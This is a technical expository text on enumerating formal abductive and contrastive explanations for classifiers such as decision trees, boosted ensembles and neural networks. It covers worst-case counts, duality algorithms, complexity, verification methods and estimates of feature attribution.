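Other classifiers have too many explanations to list. Suppose a classifier predicts the majority value of 41 yes/no features, and all 41 are yes in the instance. It takes 21 features fixed at yes to guarantee the prediction, and 21 changed to no to reverse it. Every set of 21 features is therefore both an AXp and a CXp, which makes 269,128,937,220 of each. No classifier with 41 features can have more of either for one instance, because no AXp contains another AXp, no CXp contains another CXp, and by Sperner's theorem this is the largest number of subsets of 41 elements with that property. Listing the AXps alone at 1,000 a second would take eight and a half years, although they can be described simply as all sets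 of 21 features.

Decision trees can have the same problem, despite their reputation for being easy to interpret. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that an instance can have exponentially many AXps even if the tree's depth grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

One example is a balanced tree in which every node tests a different feature. The two leaves below each of the lowest nodes give different classes, while at every higher node both subtrees would give the instance the same class. An AXp can then either include the root feature and an AXp of the subtree that the instance enters, or omit it and combine one AXp from each subtree. If each subtree has s AXps, the whole tree has s + s². From the lowest level up, the numbers of AXps are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The last number is for a tree with 63 features,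 only six of which are tested on any path. The number of CXps only doubles at each level, reaching 32.

Trees trained on real data can be worse. Audemard and colleagues report a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 AXps. Their trees for telling 4s from 9s averaged 540 nodes, and the median image had 7,392,384 AXps but only 61 CXps. Listing only minimum AXps often shortens the list, but there can be exponentially many of those too. For 16 of 1,000 images in the same dataset, the researchers stopped after finding 10,000 minimum AXps.

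For a decision tree, an auditor can get much of the useful information without listing AXps. The auditor can find all the CXps, the features common to all AXps, and the features that appear in at least one AXp in polynomial time. For another digit, which had 19,115,685 AXps, Audemard and colleagues found that six features appeared in all of them and 94 in at least one.

### Converting one family into the other

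Printing a billion AXps takes time whatever the algorithm, so it is fairer to compare running time with the total size of the input and output. Let N be the number of minimal conflicts and minimal diagnoses combined. In 1996, Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan showed that *quasi-polynomial* time is enough to compute either list from the other. The running time is at most N raised to a power that grows with N, but more slowly than log N. Such a bound lies between polynomial and exponential growth. For N = 1,024, N³ is 2³⁰, N to the power log₂ N is 2¹⁰⁰, and the exponential 2ᴺ is 2¹⁰²⁴. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

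Their method centres on testing whether two lists are complete, meaning that each consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. The test begins with quick checks that every conflict shares a component with every diagnosis and that both lists use the same components. If we delete {X2, A2} from the adder's minimal diagnoses, for example, A2 still appears in a conflict but no longer in any diagnosis, so at least one list is incomplete.

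The next check counts the sets of components that could be assumed normal. A conflict with k components shows that 1/2ᵏ of these sets are inconsistent, namely those that contain the whole conflict. A diagnosis with k components shows that 1/2ᵏ of them are consistent, namely those that contain none of its components. If the fractions add up to less than 1, some set is covered by neither list, so the lists are incomplete. The adder's two conflicts contribute 1/4 and 1/8. If {X1} is missing from the list of diagnoses, the other two contribute 1/4 each, and the total of 7/8 shows that the lists are incomplete.

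If the lists pass these checks, the algorithm picks a component and splits the problem into one case where it is normal and one where it isn't. Lists that pass the counting check must include a set with at most log₂ N components. Every set in the other list must hit this short set, so at least one component of the short set appears in a large share of the other list. Splitting on that component removes those sets from one of the subproblems, which keeps the search small.

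When the test finds the lists incomplete, it can also return a set whose status neither list determines. Calling the oracle on this set, then shrinking or enlarging it, yields a new minimal conflict or a new minimal diagnosis. Repeating Fredman and Khachiyan's test therefore builds both lists from scratch, with a number of oracle calls polynomial in their combined size.

This guarantee covers the two families together. A user who wants only one family may have to wait while the program finds exponentially many members of the other, as Ignatiev and colleagues noted about their loop for diagnoses. For example, suppose the 60-feature classifier also requires at least one odd-numbered feature to be on. It then has one more CXp, which consists of the 30 odd-numbered features.

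If the joint loop searches for the smallest CXps first, it finds the 30 pairs early. From then on, a candidate can contain at most one feature from each pair. The loop must rule out all 30 × 2²⁹ candidates with 29 features before it tries one with 30 features. An AXp rules out a candidate only if they share no features, so each AXp can rule out just 30 candidates of this size. The loop must therefore find at least 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 AXps between the thirtieth CXp and the thirty-first.

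The loop causes the delay, since 31 CXps are not hard to find. One can instead have the solver search for an input that gets a different class and leaves at least one feature of every known CXp unchanged. If such an input exists, the features it changes contain a new CXp. If none exists, the list of CXps is complete, no matter how many AXps remain unlisted. This doesn't help when there are billions of CXps.

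### The cost of a single call

The time an oracle call takes depends on the type of classifier. The table gives the worst-case complexity of checking whether a set of features is sufficient and of deciding whether a feature is in some AXp.

| Classifier | Is this set sufficient? | Is this feature in some AXp? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Linear or monotonic classifier | polynomial time | NP-complete |
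| Decision list, tree ensemble or neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a decision tree, a program checks whether every path that agrees with the held features ends in the predicted class. For a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted score, it checks whether the free features could together lower the score enough to change the class. For the classifiers in the last row, one class-changing input is enough to disprove sufficiency, but no known polynomial-time method always finds such an input or rules it out.

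Deciding whether a feature is in some AXp can be hard even when checking a single set is easy. Suppose three features of a linear classifier can lower the score by 3, 5 and 8, a fourth can lower it by 1, and the predicted class stays the same as long as the total loss is at most 11. The fourth feature belongs to an AXp exactly when some of the other three numbers add up to 11, because freeing those features then keeps the class but freeing the fourth as well could change it. Here 3 and 8 add up to 11. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. In the last row of the table, even checking one choice of features is hard. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable by guessing a set and then checking it with a perfect SAT solver.

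These are worst cases, and the boosted trees discussed earlier often took only seconds. But the size of the classifier matters, especially if a neural network makes a series of decisions. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that steer a robot, where each action affects the next input. Explaining k consecutive actions directly requires encoding k copies of the network in one query, which can make the solving time grow exponentially with k. Explaining each step separately takes less computation, but the combined explanation may contain unnecessary features, because holding a feature at one step can also fix its value at the next. Their incremental method examines the steps in order. If the program holds all features of the later steps, releasing a feature at one step can change a later action only by first changing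 the action at that step, so a query can ignore the later steps.

### Guarantees for larger neural networks

Recent methods for image classifiers require less computation because they replace the exact network with a conservative approximation and usually guarantee the prediction only for images close to the original.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that includes the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the others, the pixels held fixed are sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the program searches for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the original network's predicted class changes, this proves that the pixel under test has to stay in the explanation.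 Otherwise the program splits some merged neurons and repeats the check.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary deletion on the original network. The table gives the average time to find one AXp, restricted to nearby images.

| Images | Original network | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
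| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

Even the faster method took almost three hours to find one AXp for a traffic sign. At that rate, finding 100 for the same sign would take about 12 days. Anchors and SIS, which rely on sampling, do not guarantee that their explanations are sufficient. When the researchers checked these explanations, at most 25% were sufficient, and SIS found no sufficient ones on CIFAR-10.

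An auditor can also stop early. On MNIST with a 100-second limit, merging neurons reduced explanations to an average of 204 pixels, compared with 409 for deletion on the original network. The explanations from both methods are sufficient, but they may still contain pixels that the program had no time to test.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and frees many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately cannot justify this, because two pixels may each leave the class unchanged when freed alone but change it when freed together. FAME computes an upper bound on how much freeing each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival class. Suppose the predicted class leads by at least 5 points, and freeing three pixels could reduce the lead by at most 2, 2 and 3 points respectively. Freeing the first two would reduce the lead by at most 4 points, so FAME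 can free both. Freeing all three could reduce it by up to 7, so the bounds do not justify freeing them together. Choosing as many pixels as possible within these limits is a knapsack problem, with a separate limit for each rival class. Once FAME has freed some pixels, it recomputes the bounds on a smaller set of images, which may allow it to free more.

With this method, Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet (a deep network with connections that skip layers) on CIFAR-10. The explanations are sufficient for images within the chosen distance but not necessarily minimal, so they are weak AXps. Exact methods become intractable on this network, but where exact refinement is still practical, the researchers can measure how many unnecessary pixels remain. They first look for class-changing images to identify pixels that must stay, then run an exact method,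 VERIX+, on the rest.

Neither project tries to list both families. Approximate bounds would be a problem for the joint loop because a set may be sufficient even when the bounds fail to prove it, so the remaining pixels are not necessarily a weak CXp. The loop can record a weak CXp only if it has an actual image that the classifier assigns to a different class. When it finds neither a proof nor such an image, it has to leave the set unresolved, and the enumeration is no longer guaranteed to be complete. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification methods are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

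### Where complete enumeration worked

On tabular data with few features, complete enumeration can require little computation. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every AXp and CXp for all 17,811 instances in six datasets. Their classifiers were boosted tree ensembles with 50 trees of depth 3 for each class, and larger ensembles were not significantly more accurate.

| Dataset | Instances | AXps, mean | CXps, mean | Calls, mean | Calls, maximum | Seconds, mean |
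|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 581 | 1.4 |
| Lending (loans) | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 73 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1,426 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 134 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 7,829 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 353 | 2.9 |

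The experiment took just under ten hours of computing time. The German dataset accounted for almost half of that, despite having only 1,000 instances, and its slowest instance took 193 seconds. Averages are a poor guide to the time limit an auditor should set, since the hardest German instance needed ten times as many calls as the average.

The counts also depend on what is treated as a feature. Audemard and colleagues also used the Adult data, but some of their instances had more than 10²¹ AXps, compared with an average of 9.4 here. They used single decision trees grown without a depth limit and treated each test in a tree as a separate yes-or-no feature, which gave about 2,975 features on average. "Older than 30" and "older than 40" can then vary independently, even though nobody can be over 40 and not over 30. Grouping all the tests on age into one feature avoids these impossible combinations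 and usually leaves far fewer sets to enumerate.

### What an incomplete list supports

If enumeration has to stop early, the sets already found are still valid, because later results could not invalidate them. An auditor who finds a suspect feature in a single AXp has therefore shown that the feature can help determine the prediction, even if billions of other AXps remain unlisted.

A feature's absence from an incomplete list of AXps doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. For the wolf picture with a snout, fur and snow, the AXps are {snow} and {snout, fur}. If enumeration stops after finding {snout, fur}, the list omits snow, even though snow alone is sufficient for the prediction. An auditor who needs to rule out a feature should test it directly.

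An incomplete list of CXps also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest AXp, which can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set of the known CXps. An incomplete list of conflicts bounds the smallest diagnosis in the same way. Bassan and colleagues use the complete version, in which a minimum hitting set of all the CXps is a minimum AXp.

For example, suppose a run on an image has found 40 single-pixel CXps and 10 two-pixel CXps, and no two overlap. Every AXp then needs at least 50 pixels. If the run has also found an AXp with exactly 50 pixels, the auditor knows it is minimum without seeing the rest of either list. If the smallest AXp found so far has 70 pixels, the minimum size is between 50 and 70. The bound also holds for weak CXps, so the pixels altered by any successful adversarial example can contribute to it.

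If a run has found three AXps, no two of which share a feature, any input with a different class must differ from the original input in at least three features, one from each AXp.

Listing the sets in order of size allows some firm negative conclusions. For an image with 784 pixels, 784 calls are enough to find every single-pixel CXp, and any pixel missing from that list is absent from at least one AXp. The number of sets to test grows quickly with size, to 306,936 pairs and 80,007,984 triples. At a tenth of a second per call, testing all the single pixels would take 78 seconds, all the pairs eight and a half hours, and all the triples three months.

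The program can skip any pair that contains a CXp already found, but this may not save much. Letting the solver choose the pixels is often better. The solver searches for an image that has a different class, changes at most two pixels, and leaves at least one pixel of each known CXp unchanged. If no such image exists, the list contains every CXp with one or two pixels. Proving that no such image exists may be much harder than testing one pair, but it replaces hundreds of thousands of separate tests.

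### Estimating how often a feature appears

An auditor who also wants to know which features matter most can use *formal feature attribution* (FFA), which scores each feature by the proportion of AXps that contain it. For the wolf picture with all three features, snow, snout and fur each score 1/2. These scores don't show that snow is sufficient alone while snout and fur are sufficient only together, so they are best read alongside some of the AXps.

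A partial list can give very misleading estimates. In the original 60-feature classifier, each feature belongs to half of the AXps, so every score is 1/2. If a program lists all the AXps that contain x1 first, its estimates after half a billion AXps are still 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. A short list of more varied sets may be more useful than a long one.

Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) state in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing FFA from a complete list of CXps is #P-hard, even if every CXp has only two features. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary satisfiability problem. Their proof treats features as points in a graph and CXps as the lines between them. The AXps are then the minimal sets of points that touch every line, and counting those sets is known to be #P-hard.

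The construction in their proof miscounts some of these sets. For three points in a row, it gives four minimal sets instead of two. A simpler construction that does prove the theorem adds one new feature and pairs it with each existing feature to form additional CXps. If there were N AXps before, there are now N + 1: the N old ones, each with the new feature added, and one that consists of all the old features. The new feature's score is N/(N + 1), so anyone who could compute the score could also work out N.

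Yu and colleagues therefore estimate FFA during enumeration, using an *anytime* method, which gives a result whenever the user stops it. They use MARCO, which can search mainly for CXps or mainly for AXps and finds members of the other family along the way. Searching for CXps soon yields a varied set of AXps, because the program has to find AXps that rule out many different candidates. But later this search spends most of its time on CXps, and searching directly for AXps is faster.

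Their version starts by searching for CXps and then switches to searching for AXps. It compares the last 50 sets of each kind and switches once the AXps are on average at least twice as large as the CXps. It also switches if a new CXp is within one feature of the recent average size, which suggests that the AXps found so far are varied enough. The solver keeps everything it has learned when it switches.

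The researchers tested the three strategies on boosted trees, using 75 instances from image and text datasets. Computing the exact scores took an average of 3,255 seconds when they searched for AXps throughout, 19,312 seconds for CXps throughout, and 3,510 seconds with the switch. Searching for CXps gave the smaller error at first, but searching for AXps did so after about 4% of the slowest strategy's running time. Switching kept the error close to the better of the two for most of the run.

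These errors are known only because the program eventually finished and the researchers could compare its estimates with the exact scores. They reduced the images from 28 × 28 to 10 × 10 pixels to make that possible. When the program never finishes on a larger problem, its estimate may be stable because it has found a representative set of AXps, or because it is still listing similar ones. Rerunning it with a different feature order can expose the second case, but agreement between the runs does not bound the error.

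For decision trees, the number of AXps and every feature's score can be computed exactly instead of estimated. Audemard and colleagues translate the AXps of an instance into a logical formula with one solution for each AXp, then use a program that counts the solutions without listing them. It finished within 100 seconds per instance on 87 of their 90 datasets, and the median time on each of those was at most a second. The exceptions were Adult and two datasets about bank customers. On Adult, the program reached the time limit for 203 of 1,000 instances.
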